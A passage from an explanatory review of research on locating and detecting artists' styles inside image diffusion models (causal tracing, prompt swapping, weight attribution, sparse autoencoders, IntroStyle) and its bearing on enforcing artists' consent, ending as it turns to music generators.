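The experiments show that the signs can separate copies from ordinary pictures, but a style imitation is neither a copy nor an ordinary picture. The catalogue is still the standard test for newer detectors, including those in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026), *Broken Memories* (2026) and *JaRS* (2026).

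Some indirect evidence suggests that style imitations wouldn't trigger the prediction gap. Wen and colleagues took a quarter of their 2,000 ordinary prompts from Lexica.art, a gallery where prompts often include artists' names. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged about 20 of the ordinary prompts. Even if all 20 came from Lexica.art, that would be only 4% of the 500 prompts taken from the gallery. But the team didn't report results for prompts with artists' names, or check whether the pictures had the artists' styles.

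*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small two-layer network with activations $h(x) = [W^\top x]_+$, where $x$ is a noisy picture and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The paper proves that when training pictures are few and dissimilar, the network can learn weights $W$ whose columns are scaled copies of those pictures. A noisy version of one picture then strongly activates the neuron for its own column and few others, so the activations are "spiky". When there are many similar pictures, the columns capture what the pictures have in common, and the activations spread over many neurons.

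Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and built a detector from it. A style learned from hundreds of different works should give the spread-out pattern, so this detector should miss it. It is less clear how the detector would respond to a model fine-tuned on a dozen paintings. Such a model may have memorized some of the paintings, and its trigger phrase may affect the output strongly enough to widen the prediction gap even when the picture is new.

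A direct test would use one model and several artists, and compare four groups of pictures:

- near-exact copies of the artist's works
- new pictures that people recognise as the artist's style, with no close match in the training data
- pictures whose prompts name the artist but which don't have the style
- pictures of the same subjects with no artist in the prompt

The researchers would set the threshold on the last group and report how often each sign flags the other three, for the original model and for fine-tuned versions. No one appears to have published this test. If the signs flagged only the copies, they would help separate copying from style imitation, but an artist couldn't use them to enforce a refusal to have their style imitated.

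Even if these methods also flagged imitations, they wouldn't identify the artist. A large gap means that the prompt has an unusually strong effect, and the gap could be about the same size for a Hokusai print and a podcast cover. Enforcing one artist's refusal requires a feature specific to that artist's style.

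## Where in an image model is an artist's style represented?

Most searches for artists' styles inside image models start from the artist's name. Researchers put "in the style of Van Gogh" in a prompt, alter one part of the model, and check whether the picture still looks like a Van Gogh. This is a good way to find where the name takes effect, but it is weaker evidence about where the model stores what it has learned about Van Gogh's painting. The difference matters because a detector has to recognise his style even when nobody has typed his name.

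### Corrupting a name and repairing it

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same model. Basu, Zhao and colleagues adapted it from research on language models to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). In the first run, they generated a picture from a prompt such as "A bicycle in the style of Monet". In the second, they added random noise to the embedding of the artist's name, so the picture lost the style. In the third, they kept the noise but copied one layer's activations from the first run at every step. If the style came back, that layer's activations were enough to restore it.

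They did this layer by layer with 560 prompts, each pairing one of 80 everyday objects with one of six famous artists or the word "baroque". They used CLIP to score how well each repaired picture matched the original prompt.

The layers that could restore a style were spread widely across the main network. The first self-attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the picture, restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layers mattered little, which is surprising because the prompt enters through them.

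In the text encoder, by contrast, only one place could restore the style, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the name. Editing the weights there could break the link between an artist's name and the style, while the same edit in the encoder's other self-attention layers had no effect. But this layer played the same role for objects, colours and actions. The encoder probably combines the tokens of a name or phrase there, and there is no sign that the layer is specific to style.

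The result also didn't carry over to newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no such place in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor, or DeepFloyd, an open image generator. They suggest that it appears only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. SDXL combines two encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, which learned from text alone. In the main network, about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore what the noise had removed, and no layer in DeepFloyd had a strong effect.

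The 2024 team therefore tried withholding the artist's name from part of the model. Their method, LocoGen, replaces the name with "painting" in the prompt given to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers, while the rest receive the full prompt. It tries each group of neighbouring layers in turn and selects the one where this replacement removes the most style. Two layers were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three out of 70 were enough in SDXL. In DeepFloyd, the right layers depended on the prompt.

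Cross-attention hardly mattered in the first study but controlled style in the second. The two results are compatible because restoring a layer and withholding the artist's name from it test different things. If the name acts through two layers together, restoring only one may not bring the style back, but withholding the name from both will remove it.

### Following the name through the blocks

Many newer generators are diffusion transformers, which replace the older network with a stack of similar blocks. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) studies three of them: PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). Its method measures how much the artist's name contributes at each block during normal generation, whereas LocoGen has to generate pictures for every group of layers it tries.

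They took 1,108 artists from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, and wrote 20 prompts for each, such as "a cozy cafe by the sidewalk in the style of pablo picasso". Each prompt had a neutral partner with the same scene and a generic phrase in place of the artist. The model generated pictures from the prompts with the artists' names, and at each block the team computed the contribution of text token $j$ to patch $i$ of the picture:

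$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \right\|_2$$

The sum runs over the block's $H$ attention heads. The attention weight comes from comparing the patch's query $q$ with the key $k$ of every text token:

$$\text{attn}^h_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q^h_i \cdot k^h_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{r}\exp\left(q^h_i \cdot k^h_r/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of values in each query and key. The vector $v^h_j$ is the information that head $h$ takes from the token, and the matrix $W^h_o$ converts it into a change in the patch's activations. The contribution is the size of that change after summing over the heads. This is more informative than the attention weight alone, since a token can have a large attention weight and still change the picture very little.

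The team averaged over patches, prompts and random seeds to score each block for each artist, then ranked the blocks and took the top $K$.

A high score shows only that the name has a large effect on the activations, and the effect might have nothing to do with style. So the team generated pictures again from 30 new prompts per artist, giving the top $K$ blocks the neutral prompt and the remaining blocks the original one. In PixArt-α, they did this by changing the text that goes into cross-attention. FLUX processes the text in a separate stream that changes from block to block, so they ran both prompts and copied the neutral prompt's text stream into the top $K$ blocks.

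They measured style with CSD, the style embedding from the experiments on imitation thresholds, because they considered CLIP less reliable for style. Both earlier studies relied on CLIP, which is a reason for some caution about their results. They counted a style as removed when the swap had about the same effect as leaving the artist out of the prompt.

In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed the style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style meant withholding his name from six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's meant withholding his from about 12, nearly half the model. Very few blocks were needed for James Turrell, known for installations of coloured light, and Patrick Caulfield, who painted flat shapes with black outlines.

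Zarei and colleagues suggest that simple, abstract styles depend on fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. Their evidence is thin because it comes from asking GPT-4o whether lists of artists, grouped by number of blocks, matched known characteristics of the artists' styles, and a language model can find a pattern in almost any such list. Some of the 1,108 artists may instead need fewer blocks because the image model imitates them only faintly, so a small change is enough to remove what little style there was.

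The ranking holds up fairly well. The team checked it by trying every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the average CSD score from 0.848 to 0.767. The six top-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778, about 86% of that drop, for roughly a twenty-eighth of the computation. But the ranking can't show how many blocks are needed for a given artist, so the team had to find that out by swapping the prompts and measuring the style of the finished pictures.

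### Scoring individual weights

Swapping prompts leaves the model's weights as they were. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, changed the weights themselves, setting some of them to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Testing hundreds of millions of weights separately would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of removing a small set $S$ of them from the gradient:

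$$J(c, w) - J(c, \tilde{w}) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i \frac{\partial J(c, w)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $w$ is the original set of weights, $\tilde{w}$ is the same set with those in $S$ set to zero, and $J$ measures how strongly the model responds to a concept $c$. To remove a concept, they defined $J$ as the squared difference between the noise predictions with the concept in the prompt and with an empty prompt. Researchers use nearly the same quantity, the prediction gap, to detect copies. Each weight's score is its term in the sum, and one forward and one backward pass through the network compute all the scores. In 1,000 trials with randomly chosen weights, the estimates followed the actual changes well.

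A weight's score is positive if the weight helps produce the concept and negative if it suppresses it. Zeroing weights with negative scores, for example, raised the share of recognisable cassette players from 7% to 28%.

The team tested the styles of Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Andy Warhol and Caravaggio. They zeroed the highest-scoring weights for one artist at a time, then compared the results with the original model's pictures using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. Pictures in the target artist's style changed 1.8 to 3.7 times as much as pictures in the other artists' styles. Warhol's style was the easiest to separate. Removing Rembrandt's style could also affect Caravaggio's, and vice versa. Both painters are famous for strong contrasts of light and dark.

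Nguyen and colleagues proposed that each concept depends on a small number of weights, and that removing them leaves other concepts unaffected. For styles, their results support the first claim better than the second. A detector that monitored the "Rembrandt" weights would probably also respond to Caravaggio's style, and perhaps to any dark, candlelit interior.

### What else a name brings in

An artist's name can also affect what the picture shows. In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) mapped which regions of a picture are affected by the artist's name and which by the subject. They generated pictures with SDXL from 16,000 prompts, combining 80 subjects with 23 artists and 27 movements in four wordings. For each picture, they added up the cross-attention for the subject's word and for the style's name, kept the regions above a cut-off, and measured how much the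 two overlapped. They then subtracted this from the average overlap between either of those words and the rest of the prompt. A positive result means that the subject and style regions overlap less with each other than they do, on average, with the regions for the rest of the prompt.

The result was usually positive. For example, "giraffe" mostly affected the animal, while "Analytical Cubism" mostly affected everything around it. Among the artists, Dürer had the highest average at 0.35, Van Gogh had 0.12, and Rembrandt was the only one below zero, at −0.07. Rembrandt's values varied widely from picture to picture (standard deviation 0.17).

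The individual images are more revealing than the averages. When Ferrara and colleagues asked SDXL for a cow in Rembrandt's style, it generated a cow wearing clothes, and the clothes were among the regions that responded to his name. When they asked for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the image also included a woman. They suggest that when a subject appears often in an artist's work, the model may learn it as part of the style.

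Some artists would agree that their subjects are part of their style. Mengert, for example, cared more about her characters than her brush textures. But if subjects count as style, a block or weight that responds to "Kirchner" may be responding to women in general, and a detector shouldn't flag images just because they show women.

### Does the model store the style in those places?

All these experiments show that an artist's name affects the image through certain parts of a model, but not that those parts store the artist's style.

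LocoGen and the method of Zarei and colleagues change the text that reaches a block. If the style disappears, the block was passing on the effect of the artist's name, but the information needed to reproduce the style could be stored elsewhere in the network. Basu and colleagues (2024) found that the same layers controlled style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney. They concluded that the location depends more on a model's design than on its training data. One would expect this if the layers are only where style words take effect.

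Zeroing weights is a stronger test, but Nguyen and colleagues chose the weights by their effect on the response to a name. Some of these weights may connect the name to the style without holding the style, so a different prompt might still produce it. The team tested whether other prompts could bring back removed concepts, using two attacks that search for such prompts, but only for nudity and three kinds of object. The attacks succeeded in 40% to 69% of cases for nudity, churches and parachutes, and in about 20% for a kind of fish. These results look more like evidence that much of the knowledge was still there, although Nguyen and colleagues count them in favour of their view because some other removal methods did worse.

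Changing a model's output by editing one part of it doesn't prove that the relevant information is stored there either. Nguyen and colleagues note that, in earlier research on language models, editing layers that causal tracing had not identified could also change stored facts. Similarly, Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the parts of image models supposedly responsible for copied pictures, but could still recover the pictures using new text embeddings.

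A similar test for styles would withhold an artist's name from the selected blocks, then try to recover the style, either by searching for an embedding that produces it or by giving the model one of the artist's pictures as a reference. If the style came back, the blocks would be one route to the style but not the only place it is represented. None of these studies reports such a test.

A company enforcing artists' consent on its image generator can already read users' prompts, so it doesn't need to examine activations to learn that someone typed an artist's name. Looking inside the model is useful mainly when the name is missing from the prompt, as with a fine-tuned model that uses a trigger word such as "sks". Parts of the model that respond only to artists' names would be least helpful in those cases.

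### Features found without names

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, so they don't depend on artists' names. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained them on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can produce a picture in one step. They used activations from 1.5 million prompts and found 5,120 features in each of four blocks. The blocks appeared to specialise, and the team named three of them for composition, detail and style.

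To test this, they generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, then moved features from one generation into the other. Features from the "detail" block worked best for adding, removing or changing objects. Features from the "style" block worked best for changing style, colour and background. So the "style" block affects the general look of a picture, which is much broader than any one artist's style.

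Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found a feature for anime in FLUX.1. Adding it changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person", so its effect depends on what the model is already drawing. Most of their autoencoder's features were for objects such as hats and faces. A related method, which uses actual activations as its features, mainly picked out colours, textures and regions. Shabalin and colleagues had a language model label the features, and they warn that the model may have been picking up simple properties such as colour. A feature labelled with a painter's name could easily be a feature for particular colours, such as blue and yellow.

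Features also change during generation, which a one-step model can't show. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines these changes. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one autoencoder on four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps. They found that activity related to a concept moves from early blocks to later ones as the picture forms, so a detector that reads one block at one step could miss it. They also report that style concepts are spread across many features and that related concepts share features.

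Their method for finding a concept's features compares prompts with and without the concept and keeps the ten features in each block that differ most. These lists were only moderately stable when the random seed changed. Across eight concepts, the average overlap was 0.525, or about seven of the ten features in common.

It's often easier to find out when a feature acts than what it represents. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) switched prompts partway through generation and tried to use the five features that changed most to identify when the switch happened. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but they couldn't identify the kind of change from the same five features.

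In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After six of the 28 generation steps, for example, a user can ask what medium the finished picture will be in. The researchers then traced the answers back to parts of the generator and swapped those parts' outputs between two images being generated, such as an oil painting and a watercolour. Averaged over five attributes, including the medium, swapping 32 of 1,375 parts changed the attribute 86% of the time, compared with about 13% for parts chosen at random. Another AI model judged the pictures, and the team did not check its judgements against people's. The styles they tested were media and genres such as watercolour, ink, anime and pencil, and they didn't ask the language model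 to name an artist.

### Is any feature specific to one artist?

None of these studies demonstrates a feature that responds to one artist's style and not to the artist's movement, medium or palette. The best-supported features respond to broad categories such as anime.

This may be partly because the autoencoders were trained on captions that rarely call for a particular artist's style. Lei and Yao used 10,000 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Surkov and colleagues used machine-written captions of images from the web, which probably name few artists. An autoencoder has a limited number of features and uses them for whatever helps most in reconstructing the activations it sees, so one trained on everyday scenes is unlikely to learn the difference between Monet and Pissarro. Lei and Yao's autoencoder also left about 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained,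 which could include fine differences between artists.

Training on art would be a sensible next step, but finding candidate features wouldn't be enough. A comparison of prompts with and without "Monet" will always produce a list of the ten features that differ most, even if every one of them is for outdoor light or loose brushwork. To show that a feature is specific to Monet, researchers would have to check that it:

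- responds to his style across many subjects, including ones he never painted
- responds when the style comes from a reference picture or a trigger word and his name is absent
- stays inactive for Pissarro, Sisley and other painters with similar brushwork and colours
- stays inactive when his name is in the prompt but the picture doesn't have his style

The comparison with similar painters is probably the hardest test for a feature to pass, judging by Rembrandt and Caravaggio. It also matters most for consent, because if a feature fails it, one artist's refusal could block other people's work.

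For most artists, an image model may have no single feature that identifies their style, because a style may be a combination of elements that many artists share. A classifier that uses many activations together could still identify the artist.

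## Can a model's own activations tell whose style an image carries?

In *IntroStyle*, Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos (2024) tested whether many of Stable Diffusion 2.1's activations together can identify an artist, without training a classifier. They passed pictures through the model, summarised the activations in one block, and checked whether pictures by the same artist produced similar summaries.

### From a picture to 2,560 numbers

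The method starts with a finished picture, from either a generator or a human painter. Software compresses the picture into the grid of values that Stable Diffusion works on, then adds noise as in training, at step 25 of 1,000. With Stable Diffusion's usual settings, this multiplies the grid's values by about 0.99 and adds noise with a weight of about 0.15, so most of the picture survives. The network then processes the noisy grid with an empty prompt, so no artist's name can influence the activations.

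Stable Diffusion's network first shrinks the grid through a series of blocks, then enlarges it again through four upsampling blocks, numbered 0 to 3. Kumar and colleagues use the activations from block 1, which has 1,280 channels. Each channel has one value for every cell of the grid. For each channel $c$, they compute the mean and variance of its values $F_{c,i,j}$ over a grid of $W$ by $H$ cells:

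$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j} F_{c,i,j} \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\left(F_{c,i,j}-\mu_c\right)^2$$

The idea comes from StyleGAN, an older image generator that controls style by adjusting the mean and variance of each channel. Kumar and colleagues guessed that the same statistics would reveal style in a diffusion model.

They compare two pictures by 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift and stretch to become the other. Because they treat the channels as independent, the general formula reduces to a sum over channels:

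$$W_2^2 = \sum_c \left[(\mu_{1,c}-\mu_{2,c})^2 + (\sigma_{1,c}-\sigma_{2,c})^2\right]$$

Here is an invented example with two channels and four cells. SD stands for standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| Picture | Channel 1 | Mean | SD | Channel 2 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 |
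| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 2, 6, 2, 6 | 4 | 2 |

For A and B, the squared distance is $(2-3)^2 + (1-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 2$, so the distance is about 1.41. For A and C, the squared distance is $9 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 14$, so the distance is about 3.74. The method would therefore rank B as closer to A in style than C is.

Rearranging the cells of picture A would leave both distances the same, because a mean and a variance don't depend on where the values are. This helps the method match two pictures that share a style but show different things. It also means the method mostly ignores composition, which Alan Kenny found to be the weakest part of the imitations of his paintings.

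### Matching paintings to painters

The main test used 80,096 pictures by 1,119 artists from WikiArt. Kumar and colleagues split them at random into 64,090 reference pictures and 16,006 queries, then ranked the reference pictures by their distance from each query. They ran the same test with CSD and CLIP. The table gives the share of queries for which a picture by the same artist ranked first, in the top ten, or in the top hundred.

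| Method | First place | First 10 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntroStyle | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| CSD | 64.6% | 85.7% | 95.6% |
| CLIP | 59.5% | 83.0% | 95.2% |

Guessing would put the right artist first about 0.09% of the time, so 88.7% is far above chance. The other upsampling blocks gave similar results, between 86.6% and 88.8%. Using only the means gave 88.8%, so the variances add almost nothing.

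IntroStyle's lead over CSD disappears further down the ranking. IntroStyle's first hundred results included no picture by the right artist in about half the cases where its first choice was wrong, compared with about one in eight such cases for CSD. IntroStyle looks better for naming one artist automatically, and CSD might be slightly better for giving a human expert a long list to check.

The 88.7% may partly reflect cues other than style. A random split can put two pictures from the same series, or two photographs from the same museum, on opposite sides, so a method could match them partly by paper colour or image compression. Kumar and colleagues report no test that rules this out, and such matching could have raised the scores of all three methods.

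Another problem is that WikiArt's labels identify artists, and an artist can have more than one style. *MegaStyle* (2026) argues that this makes WikiArt unsuitable for testing style embeddings. When Kumar and colleagues mapped the pictures of nine artists, the works of the Flemish painter Jacob Jordaens fell into two clusters, and the pictures in one looked more like other painters' work than like his pictures in the other. If Jordaens were alive and wanted to forbid imitation, a registry would have to decide whether to protect both styles, including the one he shares with others.

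The most serious gap for enforcing consent is the lack of a false positive rate for the test. Some artist always ranks nearest, even for a holiday snapshot. A working detector needs to report no match beyond a maximum distance, and someone has to measure how often unrelated pictures fall within that distance. Kumar and colleagues suggest using their distances to reject pictures that are too close to a given style, but they don't test a cut-off.

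### Prompts that leave out the name

WikiArt contains human art, but a consent system would mostly check generated pictures, including ones from prompts that avoid the artist's name. In the first version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues built a test for this called Style Hacks (SHacks). They chose one well-known work by each of 25 artists and had ChatGPT write two kinds of prompts. "Hacked" prompts describe the work and its style without naming the artist or the title, and "innocent" prompts describe only the content. For each artist, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 12 pictures from each of three hacked and three innocent prompts.

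Each method then used the original work as a query to rank its 72 generated pictures, ideally putting the hacked ones first. The rankings were scored by mean average precision, which is higher when correct pictures are nearer the top. Over the first five places, IntroStyle scored 0.823, CLIP 0.794 and CSD 0.700. Over the first ten, the gap between IntroStyle and CLIP was smaller, at 0.793 to 0.782. With only 25 queries, one on which CLIP did badly could account for even the larger gap, so this is weak evidence that IntroStyle is better than CLIP at the task.

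The task is also easier than recognising an artist. The ranking for a Monet, for example, contained no imitations of other painters, so a method could do well just by telling stylised pictures from plain ones. SHacks therefore couldn't reveal whether a method confuses similar painters. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) found that CSD typically rates paintings by Isaac Levitan, one of the 25 artists, as more similar to those of Ivan Shishkin, a fellow Russian landscape painter, than to each other.

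Differences in content also make the hacked pictures easier to detect. The hacked prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave* mentions fishermen, boats and a mountain as well as the Japanese print style, while the innocent one asks only for a colossal wave with foam. The hacked pictures should therefore match the original better in content as well as style. This may be why CLIP, which is good at recognising content, came so close.

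The version that Kumar and colleagues published in 2025 replaced SHacks with a larger test, ArtSplit. It combines style prompts for 50 artists with descriptions of 100 paintings and has 12 pictures for each combination, or 60,000 in total. Each painting serves as a query, for which a method ranks all 60,000 pictures. When the query is a Van Gogh, the correct results are the pictures made with the Van Gogh style prompt, whatever they show, so a method now has to distinguish his style from those of 49 other artists.

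IntroStyle scored 0.823 for style over the first ten results (coincidentally the same as in the SHacks test), compared with 0.642 for CLIP and 0.636 for CSD. It was also the least likely to retrieve images just because they shared the query's content. On this measure, where lower is better, IntroStyle scored 0.114 and CLIP scored 0.223. A method unaffected by content would score about 0.01, so content still has some influence on IntroStyle's results.

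ArtSplit is better evidence that activations can separate one artist from another. But its style prompts name the artist, so it can't replace SHacks as a test of prompts that avoid the name. Some of ArtSplit's style prompts also describe content. The Van Gogh example includes "night sky", which would help match the resulting pictures to *The Starry Night* for reasons unrelated to brushwork.

### Resemblance and training

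The WikiArt test used only existing artworks as queries. Stable Diffusion made none of them, yet its activations were enough to match most of them to the right artist. A match therefore shows that a picture resembles an artist's work, but not that whatever produced the picture learned from that artist.

A good imitation of Monet should get the same match whether a human painter or a generator made it. The same should be true if the generator trained only on Monet's followers, or had seen hardly any art until a user fine-tuned it, like the model Ren and colleagues trained on photographs. Kumar and colleagues also point out that the reference pictures needn't come from the generator's training data. That makes the method more flexible, but the choice of reference pictures is then no evidence of what the model learned from.

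IntroStyle computes a style fingerprint by running a finished picture through a generator's network. It doesn't use the activations from when the picture was first made, so the network can belong to a different generator. Anyone could run a picture from ChatGPT through Stable Diffusion 2.1 without OpenAI's cooperation, although Kumar and colleagues tested generated pictures only from Stable Diffusion 2.1 itself.

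The method is larger than its rivals. The network up to block 1 has 808 million weights, compared with 305 million for CSD. A company that already runs Stable Diffusion would have this network in memory anyway, so checking its own pictures would add little overhead.

How much this limit matters depends on what the artist has forbidden. If they have forbidden imitation, resemblance is roughly what a detector should look for, and how the model produced it may not matter. If they have forbidden training on their work, a match gives them reason to investigate, but they would need other evidence to show a breach.

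### How early can a style be read?

A company can also read activations while its generator is making a picture, and stop before the picture is finished. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) does this for unsafe content, using the computation that the generator already performs to follow the prompt. Across five generators, it cut the time spent on blocked requests by more than 60%. Unsafe content is a broader category than one painter's style, so this result shows only that such a system can work in principle.

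IntroStyle suggests that an artist's style might become readable roughly 60% of the way through generation. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the WikiArt test with different amounts of noise, accuracy stayed about the same up to roughly step 400 of 1,000, where the noise is already slightly stronger than the picture, and dropped sharply beyond that. Generation runs from step 1,000 down to 0, so with evenly spaced steps it reaches 400 at about the 60% mark. Style could become readable earlier in a real generation, because the test used an empty prompt and a real prompt may bring stylistic information into the activations sooner.

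Broader properties can be read much earlier. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about activations in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and tested it after 6, 13 and 21 of the 28 steps. Even at step 6, when the noise still has a weight of about 0.91, their model answered questions about the final picture more accurately than a general-purpose model given a preview decoded at the same step. It did poorly with no activations, or with activations from a different picture, so it wasn't relying on the questions alone. But the comparison with the general-purpose model favours theirs, which had trained on about 2.5 million questions and answers for this task.

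Accuracy hardly changed between steps 6 and 21 for details stated in the prompt, but it generally improved for details the prompt left open, with large gains for colour and for materials and textures. If an artist's style depends on a particular palette and way of handling paint, the activations at step 6 may be enough to identify an oil painting but not yet the painter.

Yamamoto and colleagues also checked that their reader detects something the generator uses. They trained small adapters to change the activations at step 6 until the reader gave a chosen answer, such as "Pencil", to a question about the medium. They tried this for eight attributes, four of them styles such as watercolour and anime. With the strictest limit on how much a picture could change overall, the finished picture had the chosen attribute 41% of the time, compared with 17% for an existing method for steering generators.

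Researchers can also investigate the timing by changing the prompt partway through generation. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) added a concept to the prompt at different steps and used a vision model to check whether it appeared in the finished picture. They tested about 800 descriptions in five generators. Style was among the first concepts to become fixed, along with weather, season and time of day. Age and gender came later, and accessories were among the last. Concepts, including styles, became fixed earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev than in older models.

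This doesn't show that a detector could identify an artist at that point, because the experiment used broad styles such as sketch, painting and realistic, and Görgün and colleagues didn't try to read them from activations. Whether an image will be a painting might be determined early in generation, and the brushwork that distinguishes one painter from another only later.

*DifFRACT* (2026) traces how features affect one another over the four steps of FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version of FLUX. In one of its case studies, an artistic style breaks down into more general visual and verbal features. If individual artists' styles are built the same way, a detector could identify one only after enough of these features had appeared together. The search was exploratory, covering about 2,000 features and 150 graphs of their connections, so it can't show how often styles break down this way.

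None of these studies tested whether a detector could identify a particular artist from activations during generation. This may not matter much for enforcing consent, because a company can check the finished picture before showing it to the user. That takes more computing time but lets the detector use the whole picture.

### Comparing artists inside and outside the training data

Stable Diffusion 2.1 was probably trained on many of WikiArt's artists, but Kumar and colleagues don't say which. Their method may work because the network learned these particular artists' styles, or because it represents colour and texture well in general. If the first explanation is right, the method should do worse for artists who were absent from the training data, whereas under the second their absence should make little difference.

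Researchers could test whether being in the training data makes an artist's style easier to detect by comparing accuracy for artists known to be in the data with accuracy for artists known to be absent. The two groups would have to be equally distinctive, because otherwise a difference in accuracy might only mean that one group contained more painters with unusual styles. Famous artists are more likely to be in the data, and they may also be easier to recognise.

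Frochte offers a measure that would help with the matching, the discrimination gap. It takes an embedding and compares an artist's works with each other and with everyone else's:

$$g_k = w_k - c_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the median similarity between pairs of works by artist $k$, and $c_k$ is the highest median similarity between artist $k$'s works and those of any other single artist. A negative gap means that some other artist's works are typically closer to artist $k$'s than artist $k$'s are to each other. With CSD, the gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists in Frochte's own collection.

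Researchers could pair each artist in the training data with an artist outside it who has a similar gap. They would need to use the same number of works for each, because small samples make artists look less distinctive. In random draws of 89 WikiArt artists, 27.5% had a negative gap with ten works each, compared with 11.9% with all their works. The set of rival artists also matters, because adding one can lower a gap but never raise it.

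CSD might be a poor choice of embedding here, because it learned from web images with artists' names attached. If it had trained on one group of artists and not the other, it could make the first group look more distinctive. Human ratings would be a useful check.

It is also hard to prove that an artist is absent from a collection of billions of pictures. Searching for the name isn't enough, as the 15,850 extra images under "Mossa" showed. The safest choices would be artists whose work first appeared after the training data was collected, or who had never put it online.

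A more expensive experiment would avoid the need for matching. Researchers would divide a list of artists at random into two halves, then train two models on the same general collection, adding the first half's work for one model and the second half's for the other. Every artist would then be present in one model and absent from the other. The effect of training on an artist's work would be the average difference in accuracy:

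$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_k^{\text{in}} - r_k^{\text{out}}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of artists, and $r_k$ is the share of artist $k$'s test pictures that the method matches correctly, using either the model that was trained on that artist ("in") or the one that wasn't ("out"). The test pictures would have to be works that neither model was trained on, or $\Delta$ might reflect memorized works instead of style.

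A less demanding first test would be to run the WikiArt test with Ren and colleagues' model and with Stable Diffusion 1.4, its counterpart trained on art. This would show how much the matching improves with exposure to art, but not the effect of training on any one artist.

Existing benchmarks cover part of the problem. *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) uses one with images generated by models fine-tuned on known examples, which the method has to find among a million other images. Because the examples are known, the benchmark establishes what the model learned from. But the other images come from LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion's training data, so they can't represent artists the model never saw.

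No one appears to have published the full comparison. If $\Delta$ were close to zero, the detector would work equally well for artists who had opted out, but a match would be no evidence that the model had trained on an artist's work. If $\Delta$ were large, a match would be some evidence of training, but the detector would be least accurate for artists who had kept their work out of the training data. Those artists would still need protection from anyone who fine-tuned the model to imitate them.

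## Can internal features identify a songwriter, singer or speaker?

Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Encoder*, tried to identify the artist from a music generator's activations while it was still making the song. They gave the lyrics of well-known songs to ACE-Step 1.5, which turns lyrics into a finished song, and trained linear probes to tell whose lyrics they were. The prompts didn't name the artist or describe the music.

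### From lyrics to an artist

In ACE-Step 1.5, a diffusion transformer generates the audio. Its cross-attention receives input from three encoders, one each for a caption describing the music, a reference recording and the lyrics. The lyric encoder passes embeddings from the language model Qwen3 through eight layers of its own. The main experiment left the caption and reference recording empty, so the songs differed only in their lyrics and random starting noise.

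They used the listening site Last.fm to pick 20 popular artists in each of five genres: pop, rock, hip-hop, R&B and country. They then took each artist's 20 most popular songs from the lyrics site Genius, leaving out remixes, covers and anything released after 2024. This gave 2,000 songs by 100 artists. When artists named themselves in their lyrics, the team replaced the name with similar-sounding words. Other clues to an artist's identity, such as the names of collaborators or home towns, may have remained.

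"Artist" here means the performer Genius lists for the song, who may not have written it. If a probe confuses two country singers, the reason might be that they record songs by the same writer. So the experiment only indirectly tests whether activations can identify a songwriter.

For each song, the team averaged the activations over all the tokens to get one list of numbers $a$. The probe turns this into a probability for each artist $y$:

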